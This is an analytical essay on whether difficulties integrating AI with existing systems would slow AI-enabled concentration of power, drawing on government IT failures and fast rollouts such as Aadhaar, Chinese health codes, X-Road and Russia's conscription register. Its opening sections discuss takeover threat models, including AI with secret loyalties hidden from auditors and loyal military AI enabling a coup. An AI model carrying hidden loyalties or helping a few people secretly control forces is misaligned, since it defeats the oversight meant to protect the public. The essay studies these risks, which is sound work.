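Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI might never become powerful enough, or an intelligence explosion might be small or not happen. Regulators, voters and others who have power today might defend it successfully. People might also distrust AI so much that they use it less, and would-be autocrats might worry that it would turn on them. The list does not include the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, which comes up only in a footnote. The footnote says that integration delays would limit AI companies' revenue at first but that investors would probably fund them anyway.

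Hadshar may have left it out deliberately. When Qureshi suggested that red tape might slow everything down, Hadshar answered that some routes to concentrated power do not require speed. A head of state could gradually put personally loyal AI into the armed forces, even if several companies sold equally good systems. Growing wealth and control over information could also concentrate power slowly. On this view, delay changes how power becomes concentrated but does not prevent it.

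However, she also said that she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual pace. She doesn't think that pace is plausible, but integration friction is one of the main reasons someone might. The guide also counts it as a reason for hope if distrust leads people to use AI less, and incompatible software would reduce use too. Leaving out friction therefore looks more like an oversight than a judgement. Including it would change some of her scenarios much more than others.

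### Where friction matters most and least

| Route to power | What the AI must connect to | Who can obstruct it | Likely effect of friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state expands surveillance | Records held by many agencies and companies | Agencies, courts, data owners | Delay, and a ceiling where data is missing |
| A leader replaces officials with loyal AI | Every register and payment system the officials use | The officials themselves, courts, suppliers | Long delay |
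| A leader deploys loyal military AI | New weapons and command networks | Officers, legislators, suppliers | Delay, possibly short in a crisis |
| A developer uses AI in-house | Mostly the company's own systems | Its staff and board | Little, until it acts outside the company |

An existing state that wants to watch its population faces the most friction, because it depends on records that many different bodies collected for other purposes. An AI developer using its own models faces the least, because it owns the models and most of the code and can give an AI system access without a public procurement process. Companies already use new models internally months before they release them, and Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace their researchers, leaving a few executives in charge of a vast AI workforce.

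The developer faces friction again when it tries to turn this advantage into political power. Davidson told AXRP that a company has the best AI from the start but would have to hide any secret loyalties from auditors, perhaps for years. He said a president would have to fight for control of the best AI, but could then demand loyal systems openly.

Davidson also described an integration problem that might stop the company. A modern military would have hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the company's AI would have to design all of them so that a few people could secretly control the whole force. Contractors and military security staff would be looking for this kind of flaw. He said the task might be "really hard".

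Standardisation would make systems easier to connect. But Forethought warns that if AI from a single project designed most of the weapons in a hurry, it might reuse the same software, so that a few vulnerabilities could compromise most of them. Armed forces therefore have a reason to keep some of their systems different, even though that makes them more expensive to connect.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, which he called "very made up". He reached it partly by supposing that two of the steps had about a 40% chance each. He doubted, among other things, whether plotters could spread secret loyalties through military systems and be confident that the AI was not secretly disloyal to them as well. If those technical difficulties alone explain why one of the steps has only a 40% chance, they cut the risk from that route by more than half.

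## What failed government IT programmes show

Governments have spent billions on joined-up computer systems that never worked as planned, despite having ample money, legal authority and ministers' support. How far these failures suggest that no state could combine its records well enough to control its citizens depends on why they happened. They would be good evidence if nobody can join data on that scale, but much weaker evidence if the systems failed for reasons a surveillance project could avoid, such as having to replace software that thousands of people use every day.

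Auditors have examined three of these failures in detail: a health records programme in England, a case file system at the FBI and a network of sensors on the US border with Mexico.

### One record for every patient

The Department of Health launched the National Programme for IT in the NHS in 2002. Its central aim was to give every patient in England an electronic record that GPs, hospitals and community clinics could all open. In 2003 and 2004 the department signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion, with four suppliers. The suppliers had to install new records software in all NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and other services, by the end of 2007 and finish adding features by 2010. By March 2011 the department had spent £6.4 billion on the whole programme and expected it to cost £11.4 billion in total, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme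 for IT in the NHS* (2011).

Progress was worst in the acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The table leaves out stopgap systems the department paid for where a trust could not wait.

| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems in the contracts by March 2011 | Systems delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acute trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
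| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

The department cut the programme's scope by much more than its cost. In London it dropped all 1,243 GP practices, the ambulance service and about half of the acute trusts, but saved only £73 million on a £1,021 million contract. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records was not value for money. The department disagreed, partly because it paid suppliers only after a trust had confirmed that its system worked.

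The suppliers had expected to install much the same software everywhere, but each trust needed far more tailoring than they had planned for. This led to arguments about who should pay. Fujitsu, the supplier for the south of England, saw the changes as new requirements, while the department saw most of them as repairs needed to make the system fit for use. The department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. Accenture, another supplier, set aside $450 million for expected losses and handed its contracts to a competitor. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the parliamentary committee on public spending, said that a "one-size-fits-all system" had proved unworkable, according to UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). Much of the difficulty was organisational, because programmers could not decide on their own how hundreds of hospitals should work.

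The government announced in September 2011 that it would split the programme into its component parts. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013) gives a lifetime cost of £9.8 billion, which leaves out the future costs of Lorenzo (the unfinished records system for the north, the Midlands and the east) and any compensation from the dispute with Fujitsu. The department forecast £10.7 billion in benefits, but 65% of them were still to come. In UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013), Richard Bacon, a member of Hodge's committee, complained that the separate parts were "still racking up big costs".

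Other parts of the programme worked. The department spent about £2 billion on national systems, including a broadband network and a way to share X-rays electronically, and had nearly finished them by 2011. A network can carry files between two hospitals even if they write up their patients' notes differently.

In late 2009 the department stopped trying to replace every system. It let acute trusts keep what they had and began writing common standards so that different systems could exchange records. It estimated that this would cost at least £220 million, about a twentieth of the £4.3 billion it still planned to spend on supplying and installing care records systems. The auditors warned that a wider mix of systems made it less likely that they would all be compatible, but the department had concluded that it could connect records without making everyone use the same software.

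### Eleven years to replace a case file system

Until 2012 FBI agents kept their cases in the Automated Case Support system, which dated from 1995. They could not sign documents in it, so the official records were signed printouts. In June 2001 the FBI hired a contractor, SAIC, to modernise its main investigative software as part of Trilogy, a project that also covered new computers and a new network. SAIC was going to give the old system a web interface, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the FBI decided it needed an entirely new system. It wanted this system, the Virtual Case File, to let agents manage cases electronically and share them across the bureau.

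*Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, reported that Trilogy's budget had risen from $379.8 million to $581.1 million, and the software's share from $119.2 million to $170 million. Congress had provided $78 million to speed up the work, but the FBI finished the computers and network in April 2004, only a month before the original deadline. SAIC delivered a first version of the Virtual Case File in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it because it did not work. In February 2005 the FBI told senators that the project had probably failed and had wasted $104 million, according to Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005).

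The auditors blamed vague and changing requirements, weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and a lack of continuity among managers. The FBI also had no overall plan showing how its systems fitted together. A better-run organisation could fix all these problems.

The FBI tried again in 2006 with Sentinel. The bureau gave Lockheed Martin a $305 million contract and expected to finish in December 2009 at a total cost of $425 million. The first phase, in June 2007, gave agents a web portal to the old system's data, similar to what the FBI had planned before September 2001. It arrived only about two months late, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit III* (2007). Replacing the old system took far longer. In June 2010 Mitre, a non-profit research organisation that advises the government, estimated that the FBI would need another six years and $351 million to finish.

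That October the FBI took over the work from Lockheed Martin and adopted agile development, in which programmers release small working pieces often and test them with users. It put a complete Sentinel into use in July 2012, about two years after Mitre had predicted that the work would take six years. By 2014 the budget had reached $551.4 million, including two years of running costs and some new features, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014).

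Friction therefore delayed the FBI's new case file system but did not prevent it. The bureau failed at the same task twice, the second time with a larger budget, and succeeded after changing who did the work and how. The system arrived eleven years after SAIC's contract and eight years after the original deadline. That delay could be politically important, since it spanned two presidential elections. But neither the 2005 failure nor Mitre's 2010 estimate showed the limit of what the FBI could do.

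Sentinel did fall short of the original plan in some ways. The FBI dropped 17% of the requirements for case management and 22% of those for writing documents, often because other systems already did the job. It also kept using some older systems that Sentinel was meant to absorb. The inspector general surveyed 2,513 employees, and 1,150 replied. Most respondents thought Sentinel had made the FBI better at its work and at sharing information, but only 42% of those who used its search tool often got the results they needed. Twenty people wrote that the old system's search had been better.

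### A virtual fence

In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security conceived SBInet (Secure Border Initiative Network). Unlike the NHS and FBI programmes, it was an attempt to build a surveillance system from scratch. Radar, cameras and ground sensors would detect people crossing the border, and software would combine the signals into one live picture for agents in command centres and vehicles. Boeing won the main contract in 2006.

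The first stage of the border surveillance system would cost about $1.3 billion, according to GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010). The department cut the stage's planned coverage from 655 miles of border to 387. It also lowered its standards enough to accept a system that identified fewer than half of the items of interest crossing the border. A prototype covering 28 miles was eight months late because Boeing had trouble connecting the cameras and radar to the software. GAO blamed poorly defined requirements, the limits of the equipment on the market and pressure to meet ambitious deadlines.

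In January 2011 the homeland security secretary cancelled further purchases. GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology* (2011) reports that the department had spent nearly $1 billion and covered 53 miles of the Arizona border, or about $19 million a mile. Installing the equipment accounted for only $164 million of that.

The cancelled programme still left the Border Patrol with useful equipment. *Border Security* (Stana, 2011), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, describes 15 sensor towers that agents in Arizona kept using. Officials said the towers let them watch areas continuously for the first time, although bad weather and hilly terrain reduced what they could see. These were users' opinions, and the army had not finished its independent tests when the secretary cancelled the programme.

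Integration was the weakest part of SBInet. Engineers failed to add signals from the Border Patrol's existing video towers and mobile radar units to the live picture, or to send that picture to agents' vehicles, because this was difficult and expensive. Boeing's design was also closed, so adding a newer radar or camera would have taken a lot of extra work. SBInet is therefore evidence against the idea that a government can avoid these problems by building new systems beside the old ones, because new equipment from different manufacturers can be hard to connect too.

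But the government expanded border surveillance without solving this problem. Its next plan used a mix of existing equipment chosen to suit each area, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion over ten years. In 2014 the Border Patrol extended the plan from Arizona to the whole southwest border. By January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had mapped 585 surveillance towers there. EFF's count covers several programmes, so it isn't directly comparable with SBInet's 15 towers, but it shows that towers kept spreading after SBInet was cancelled. Fortune (2026) reports that the government will rely on sensors and towers for about 535 miles where it plans no wall. According to Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026), the government wants to triple the number of towers over the next decade.

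A border is also easier to watch than a city. An agent who sees someone crossing the desert at night can send a patrol without knowing the person's name, so the towers do not need a connection to a tax or vehicle database. The nurse at the demonstration is harder to pick out, because thousands of people have an ordinary reason to be in the same street.

### Programmes that politicians stopped

Politicians ended two other programmes before anyone could find out whether they would work.

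The UK's Identity Cards Act 2006 provided for a National Identity Register, which would have supplied the shared identifier that many government databases lack. The Home Office first planned to build one new database, but later in 2006 it decided to spread the register across three existing government databases. Opposition parties promised to abolish the scheme and did so after forming a coalition government in 2010. Only about 15,000 people had obtained cards. In February 2011 officials destroyed the hard drives that held the register.

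The government kept the part of the scheme that required many foreign nationals to hold biometric residence permits. Political resistance therefore protected British citizens, who could vote against the scheme, much better than migrants, many of whom could not. Citizens' protection may not last, since Keir Starmer's government announced a new digital identity scheme in September 2025.

Total Information Awareness was a US military research programme that began in 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. Its researchers wanted to search many databases at once, potentially including records of ordinary people's travel and purchases, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. After a public outcry, Congress closed Poindexter's office in September 2003.

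Congress allowed some of the work to continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency (NSA) under new names. The UK's register was harder to revive because Parliament had ordered officials to destroy the data, and they did so in public.

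These programmes show that public opposition can stop a control system, but they provide little evidence about technical friction. The register's designers had found a way to avoid building a new database, and Poindexter's researchers never got to test their tools on the full range of records they had in mind.

### How often large projects go wrong

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often projects fail. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier collected data on 1,471 IT projects, mostly in US public agencies, for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The projects cost 27% more than planned on average. But one in six went badly wrong, and these cost about three times their budgets and took almost 70% longer than planned, on average.

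By this measure the FBI's troubles were not extreme. Trilogy's budget rose by 53% and Sentinel's by 30%, partly to pay for running costs. But overruns do not show whether a system worked. The Virtual Case File went 43% over budget and gave agents nothing they could use, while Sentinel became part of their daily work.

Suppose a government needs five new systems to control its population, and each has a one-in-six chance of disaster. Assume that a disaster leaves nothing usable and that the risks are independent. The government then has a 40% chance of getting all five at the first attempt. If it needed 20 systems, the chance would be less than 3%. But a government can try again, as the FBI did. If it gets one more attempt at any system that fails, with the same odds, its chance of getting all five rises to 87%. Repeated attempts can therefore mean that failures only delay the government,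 as long as somebody keeps paying and the voters allow it.

Such delays can be very long, as with the slow replacement of the US government's critical legacy systems. GAO's 2025 review reported that agencies typically spend about 80% of their IT budgets, which total more than $100 billion a year, on running and maintaining existing systems. Of the eleven systems it listed as most in need of modernisation, seven had known security weaknesses. An intruder who exploited one might be able to steal the records without understanding the decades-old code that processes them. The agency that owns the system can often copy the records legally and much more easily, also without understanding the code.

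### Copying the files instead

While SAIC was failing to replace the FBI's case file system, it was also helping to build the Investigative Data Warehouse, which copied the case files and let agents and analysts search them together with records from other agencies. Most of the public details come from records that EFF obtained by suing the FBI. The FBI began paying for the warehouse in the 2002 financial year and finished the main system in 2005, the year it gave up on SAIC's replacement system, the Virtual Case File (EFF, 2009).

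The FBI's *Investigative Data Warehouse Program Overview* (2006), a set of internal slides, compares the goals of 2003 with the results.

| Measure | Goal | Result by spring 2006 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data sources | 40 | 53 |
| User accounts | 5,000 | 12,432 |
| Records or documents | 100–200 million | 587 million |
| Response time for a search | 3–5 seconds | 3–8 seconds (median) |

The slides also asked for more money, so the FBI had a reason to present the warehouse as a success. Only 1,200 to 1,600 people used it in a typical week, about one account in nine. But the warehouse clearly worked, and 72% of its documents came from outside the FBI, including CIA reports, State Department records of lost passports and Treasury reports of suspicious payments. The FBI had therefore overcome organisational and legal friction as well as technical friction, helped by the fear of terrorism after 2001.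 In 2005 the FBI said searches that used to take days now took minutes.

The old case file system was one of the warehouse's sources. The FBI could copy the system's documents even though it could not yet replace the software that agents used to write them.

Copying records is easier than replacing the system that holds them. Agents could keep working as before, so the warehouse's builders did not have to persuade them to change their habits or agree on how to run a case. An error in the copy might mislead an analyst but would not damage the original. The FBI could also add one source at a time, and each was useful immediately, whereas a replacement case file system is of little use until it can do almost everything the old one did. The warehouse could also hold scanned pages and plain text beside structured data, so its records did not all have to be in the same form.

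Analysts also used the warehouse to link records in bulk. For example, the FBI could compare every suspicious payment report with all of its terrorism files and list the people who appeared in both. A police force could compare number plate records with the vehicle register in the same way, and would need to read both databases but not change them.

A copy of the data keeps the errors and gaps in the original, and it goes out of date unless somebody refreshes it. It also cannot carry out a decision. A list of demonstrators in a data warehouse will not suspend the licence of a nurse who is on it, although an officer with a printed list can still arrest her.

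The health programme and the Virtual Case File are therefore better evidence about running institutions than about watching people. A leader who wanted AI to replace hospital managers or FBI supervisors would need software that could do their daily work. Unless AI made that software far easier to build, the leader would face much the same obstacles as the people who ran these programmes. But the leader could use copies of existing records to start identifying who had attended a demonstration.

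### Failures in public, successes in secret

The Justice Department's inspector general published ten reports on Sentinel, but the warehouse received far less public scrutiny. The FBI classed it as a national security system, so the law did not require the bureau to publish a privacy assessment. The FBI carried out internal assessments, but one of its lawyers advised colleagues in 2005 not to draw Congress's attention to them. In 2007 the inspector general reviewed the department's major IT systems without obtaining the warehouse's assessments. EFF requested records in August 2006, sued that October and received the first documents nearly a year later, with the names of many data sources blacked out.

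A list of well-known government IT projects will include most of the large public-service projects that failed but probably few of the secret control systems that succeeded. An estimate of a police state's chances of building such a system would probably be too low if it were based on that list.

Secrecy can hide failures as well. The public learned about the NSA's Trailblazer programme, which was meant to help the agency analyse intercepted communications, only because insiders and journalists exposed its problems. In April 2005 Michael Hayden, then head of the NSA, told senators that it was several hundred million dollars over budget and years late. A classified project has fewer outsiders to point out mistakes, and its managers can hide a bad result. So control systems might fail more often than the public record suggests.

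A fair comparison would need a register that listed every large project when the government approved it, before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Each entry would record whether the project was meant to provide a service or to monitor and control people, and whether it replaced software, copied data or built something new. It would also record the planned cost, deadline and features, and what people were using five years later. Without that last item, SBInet would appear only as a cancellation, with no record of the towers that agents kept. Auditors with security clearance could include classified projects and publish only the totals.

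In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general made a partial list of this kind, counting 38 major systems that the department was running or developing, 21 of them at the FBI. That is too few for the comparison. If one in six service projects failed and one in three control projects did, a researcher would need about 100 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A usable list would also have to separate copying from replacing. Otherwise control systems might appear to succeed more often only because more of them were copies.

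## What fast integrations show

Some governments have built systems covering most of their people in a few years, and occasionally in a few weeks. India gave a billion people identity numbers in five and a half years. Chinese cities put coloured health passes on residents' phones early in the Covid pandemic, almost as soon as officials asked for them. Estonia connected its public databases without merging them. Russia took about two years to launch a conscription register nationwide, and the register still works only some of the time. None of these projects depended on recent advances in AI, so whatever made them fast was already available to governments.

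### A number for a billion people

In 2009 the Indian government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) to give every resident a 12-digit number, known as Aadhaar. Indians already had ration cards, voter cards and tax numbers, but these had no shared identifier. UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar number on 29 September 2010. It took three months to issue a million and another six months to reach ten million, according to a UIDAI press release (2011). Reaching a billion took half as long as the FBI had taken to replace its own case files. UIDAI issued the billionth number on 4 April 2016, when 93% of adults had one, according to Business Standard's *UIDAI generates a billion (100 crore) Aadhaars* (2016).

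UIDAI required only a name, sex, age, address, photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. It did not ask about caste, religion or income, and it did not have to define a household. Nobody had to give up an existing card or abandon working software. UIDAI paid state governments, banks and other registrars about 50 rupees for each successful enrolment, and most of them hired private firms to do the enrolling. By 2017 it had spent about 90 billion rupees, a little over one US dollar per ID number.

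The hard part was making sure nobody received two numbers. According to Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*, the enrolment computer encrypted each person's data and sent it to a central repository, where software validated it and then compared the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled. If there was no match, UIDAI issued a number; otherwise, a person reviewed the case. UIDAI hired three competing companies to do the matching.

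The risk of a false match grows with the database. If ξ is the chance that two different people's biometrics match, a newcomer compared with n people has a 1 − (1 − ξ)ⁿ chance of matching at least one of them, according to a critique of the scheme by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. When the database held 84 million people, the system wrongly flagged 0.057% of newcomers, about six times the rate the centre had calculated from the specified accuracy. But at a million enrolments a day, that meant checking only about 570 cases, according to Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*.

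The critics were right that the problem would grow. If each comparison stayed as reliable as it was then, the software would flag about 0.68% of newcomers to a database of a billion people, or 6,800 people a day. At ten minutes a case, about 140 clerks could check them all. UIDAI (2012) estimated that its software missed only 0.035% of real duplicates. Some errors had nothing to do with the software. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, list operators using their own fingerprints to help residents enrol as one cause of suspected duplicates.

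Missing information had stopped US officials from matching the voter file reliably. UIDAI got past this limit by collecting the information it needed itself, but it had to bring a billion people to a fingerprint scanner to do so.

### What the number left undone

After UIDAI issued the numbers, the databases still had to be joined. Each welfare office had to add the numbers to its own lists, and each ration shop needed a scanner and a connection to check a customer's fingerprint. The errors that UIDAI had avoided by collecting so little appeared at this stage, when clerks copied numbers wrongly or never received them. Manual labourers and old people also often have worn fingerprints, which are harder to match. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that 88% of identity checks for government services succeeded. Many people whose checks failed got through on a second try,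 but some went home without food.

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial of fingerprint checks for subsidised grain, covering about 15 million people in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Some areas began requiring the checks earlier than others. The requirement alone did not reduce theft from the programme, and people who had not already linked an ID number to their ration card received 10% less. When the state later used the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send each shop, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount that reached legitimate recipients.

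Parliament passed a law governing Aadhaar only in March 2016, days before the billionth number was issued. When the Supreme Court ruled on that law in September 2018, nearly every adult was already enrolled. By four votes to one, the judges let the government demand Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax returns. They struck down rules linking it to bank accounts and mobile phones, stopped private companies from requiring it, and cut the time UIDAI could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. A year later Parliament amended the law to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed.

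### Three colours on a phone

The city of Hangzhou launched a health code on 11 February 2020 with Alipay, the payment app run by an affiliate of Alibaba. A resident entered a name, national ID number, address, recent travel and any symptoms. Software compared the answers with official data, such as lists of infected people and their contacts, and returned a coloured square. Green let the holder move around, while yellow and red meant quarantine. Guards at stations, shops and housing blocks checked the colour. Within about a week, more than 100 cities had adopted Alipay's code, and Alipay's rival Tencent was supplying others through its messaging app, WeChat.

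For commercial reasons, Alipay and WeChat had already put their apps on most Chinese smartphones and tied accounts to users' legal names, so a city did not have to distribute an app or check anyone's identity. It supplied its lists and ordered the guards to look at the result. The difficulty of integration still limited cities' options, since they could move this quickly only by working with one of the two companies. The New York Times examined the Alipay version in March 2020 and found that it sent the user's location and an identifying code to a server connected to the police.

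The codes spread much faster inside cities and provinces than between them. Each local government set its own rules and used its own data, so a traveller with a green code in one province often had to apply for another on arrival. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments. Accepting each other's codes through pairwise agreements would require 465 agreements, while a common format would require only 31 conversions.

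China's central government published a national standard for health codes in April 2020, but in December its health ministry was still telling provinces to recognise one another's codes. The standard did not remove the main obstacle, which was that provincial leaders answered for outbreaks on their own territory and a neighbour's green code was only as reliable as that province's testing. China had one-party rule, a working identity number and a national emergency, yet it could not quickly get its provinces to trust each other's data.

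### 1,317 red codes in Zhengzhou

On 18 April 2022, customers of several small rural banks, most in Henan province, found they could not withdraw their savings, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. In June many of them planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Some arrived by train with a green health code, but it turned red when they scanned the QR code at the station exit, so they could not leave the station, according to Patricia Thornton, a scholar of Chinese politics.

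The city's discipline inspectors found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code at a site in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them while they were elsewhere. Two officials in the city's Covid command made the decision and three other people carried it out, according to SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) identifies one of the five as an executive at a big data company.

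This is function creep, the use of a system or dataset for a purpose other than the one it was built for. It required very little new integration, because the system could already change the colour of a person's code and the officials needed only a list of depositors. Bankston and Soltani estimated that tailing one suspect covertly takes five agents, whereas in Zhengzhou five people obstructed 1,317 depositors. That comparison omits the many thousands of guards who checked codes across China, but they were already at their posts because of Covid and did not have to know about the banks. A guard who would have refused to arrest a depositor could turn away someone with a red code and believe he was preventing an outbreak.

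The case also shows how such a tool can fail. The red codes stood out because the depositors came from low-risk areas, while travelling companions who had no money in the banks kept their green codes. Depositors compared their experiences online, and the story became a national scandal within days. Zhang (2022) reported in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* that a national health official said nobody should use the codes for anything except controlling the epidemic. The city punished the five people responsible.

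Three weeks later some depositors' codes turned red again. Many said their codes turned green immediately after a call to the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). On 10 July hundreds of people protested in Zhengzhou anyway. Thornton writes that police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and that dozens went to hospital. The next day the authorities promised to start repaying the smaller depositors. The red codes had made protest harder for a few weeks, but the city still needed physical force and eventually had to promise repayments.

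### How a request travels on X-Road

Estonia took a different approach with X-Road, which began operating in 2001. It is a shared set of rules and software through which agencies and companies can ask one another for records, and each of them keeps its own database. Every resident has an 11-digit personal code that serves as the shared identifier. Suppose that an Estonian police officer wants to know where the nurse works:

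1. The officer logs in to the police system with an ID card and enters the nurse's personal code.
2. The police system passes the request to a gateway, called a security server, which signs it with a key belonging to the police.
3. The gateway finds the tax authority's gateway in a directory that the central operator distributes, and sends the request straight there over an encrypted connection.
4. The tax authority's gateway checks the signature, and checks whether the tax authority has given the police system permission to use this service. If it has not, the request fails.
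5. The employment register, which the tax authority holds, returns only the fields that the service covers, such as the employer's name.
6. Both gateways keep a signed and time-stamped record of the exchange.

The central operator can see who belongs to X-Road but not what the messages contain, which removes the main weakness of an ordinary hub. The police never get a copy of the whole register, and residents can look up online which agencies have viewed some of their records. However, the tax authority knows only that the police asked. It relies on the police to decide which officers may ask and to check that they have a good reason.

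Supporters of this design see it as a way to join up a government without creating a central file, and in normal times it works that way. An intruder who breaks into one agency does not get the others' records, and an agency that suspects abuse can withdraw its permission. But X-Road also removes nearly all the technical friction that would slow a government trying to build a central file. Estonia has about 1.4 million residents, so a program that asked an agency for one person's record each second could copy the register of the whole population in about 16 days. Estonian law forbids agencies to build such duplicate databases, and the gateways' logs would reveal the attempt.

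Consent and law are almost all that protects Estonians from such a project. X-Road disperses power as long as the tax authority can refuse to share data with the police. A leader who controlled both could order the permissions changed in an afternoon, and the identifiers, formats and connections would already exist. An old ministry with twenty incompatible databases would serve its citizens worse, but it would also be slower to carry out an autocrat's orders. Estonia accepted the risk of abuse to get public services that work, and its courts and elections have so far kept the agencies' permissions meaningful.

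### Russia's conscription register

After Russia invaded Ukraine and ordered a mobilisation in 2022, many men avoided the army by not being at home when the summons arrived. President Vladimir Putin signed a law to stop this on 14 April 2023. Kozlov (2023) reported in *‘As Quietly as Possible’* that parliament had voted on the law's second and third readings in 23 minutes, and that some lawmakers complained they had seen the full 55-page text only an hour before the session.

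The law ordered a single register of everyone liable for military service. *Electronic call-up notices and other amendments to the law on military duty*, a guide by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, lists sources that would supply its data, including the police, the tax service, courts, the pension fund, the election commission, hospitals, universities and employers. Nobody needs the person's consent. A summons counts as delivered when it appears in the person's online account. If the enlistment office cannot tell whether someone received it, the summons counts as delivered seven days after it enters the register.

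From that moment the person may not leave Russia, and the register generates the ban automatically. Anyone who has not appeared 20 days after the date in the summons also may not drive, take out a loan, or register a business, home or vehicle. Ignoring a mobilisation summons is still not a crime, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026), so the state relies on these bans to make people turn up.

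In April 2023 the digital minister said the full register could not start before that autumn (Conflict Intelligence Team, *Mobilization in Russia for Apr. 11–12, 2023*, 2023). A year later the government gave the digital ministry until 31 October 2024 to finish building it, after which the Defence Ministry would load the data and start using it (Stary Oskol administration, notice for residents, 2024). Before that deadline, the chairman of parliament's defence committee moved the launch to 1 January 2025 because the database still needed work (The Moscow Times, *Russia Delays Launch of Digital Military Summons Until 2025, Lawmaker Says*, 2024). The register ran in test mode in three regions until May 2025, when a group that helps deserters announced a nationwide launch (The Moscow Times, *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System*, 2025), about a year and a half after the earliest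 date the minister had given.

Russia's military register was not fully working after its launch. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), found that electronic summonses had appeared in 20 regions by the end of October 2025, and that the travel ban was the only restriction officials were applying. It also found that border guards could not always see that a traveller had a summons. In December 2025 hackers released files from one of the register's main developers. IStories' *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry* (2025) concluded from them that the register was almost complete and held data on 25 million people.

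Other agencies began to act on the register in March 2026. Lawyers received complaints from men who had been refused a driving licence or a property transfer, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026). By then even a notice asking a man to update his details triggered a travel ban. Estate agents started checking buyers and sellers for overdue summonses, although a member of their national guild told the Moskva news agency that officials were applying the property restrictions only in some regions.

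The best figures on the travel ban come from Get Lost, a group that helps Russians avoid the army. Between 18 and 31 August 2026 it heard from 73 conscripts who had tried to leave the country, of whom 50 got out and 23 did not (The Moscow Times, *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России*, 2026). Because these men had contacted the group, they may not be typical. Their stories suggest that the register and the border guards' system did not always match. One man saw no ban in the register before his flight to Yerevan, was stopped at passport control, and found the ban in the register a few minutes later. Another crossed into Kazakhstan although the register showed a ban. A man from Novosibirsk persuaded his enlistment office to lift the ban, but two days later the guards' computer still showed it and they turned him back again.

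A border that stops only about a third of conscripts may still be a good deterrent. A man who learns that he has a one-in-three chance of being stopped, and can't find out beforehand whether he will be, may decide not to buy a ticket.

Meanwhile the state is asking for more data. In August 2026 the Defence Ministry drafted an order that would give military officials access to the incomes, credit histories, criminal records and phone numbers of conscripts and their relatives, Mironov (2026) reported for the state broadcaster in *Военкоматы могут получить доступ к полному досье на военнообязанных*. In December a rights group said that enlistment offices were re-registering emigrants who had returned for a short visit. The group suspected that border guards were now sharing their data directly, but Meduza found no direct evidence of this in *Russia’s draft offices have begun re-registering some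 emigrants*.

### Which conditions a ruler can create

Seven conditions recur in these cases, though no case had all of them.

| Condition | Aadhaar | Health codes | X-Road | Conscription register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | Created by the project | National ID number | Personal code | Existing state numbers |
| New system, old ones left alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little data per person | Yes | Fairly little | Only what each request needs | No |
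| Phones already in use | Not needed | Essential | Not needed | Helpful |
| One sponsor | UIDAI | One per city or province | A state agency | Two ministries in turn |
| Tolerance of error | High | High | Low | High |
| Emergency | No | Pandemic | No | War |

Any government can choose to build a new system and leave its existing software running, and this probably saves the most time. All four projects did so, while the NHS programme and the FBI's Virtual Case File tried to replace existing software. The US government has since built a national citizenship database in 58 days, using records that its agencies already held. A ruler can also easily name one sponsor, at least on paper, but the advantage disappears quickly where that sponsor's authority ends, as it did in China's provinces.

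A shared identifier takes longer. India took five and a half years, using paid enrolment agents and the prospect of welfare payments to draw people in. A poorer or less trusted state might need longer. In many countries, citizens have had such numbers for decades, so a new ruler can use them without repeating that work. Where no number exists, creating one gives opponents something visible to fight, as it did for the British campaigners who defeated the identity register.

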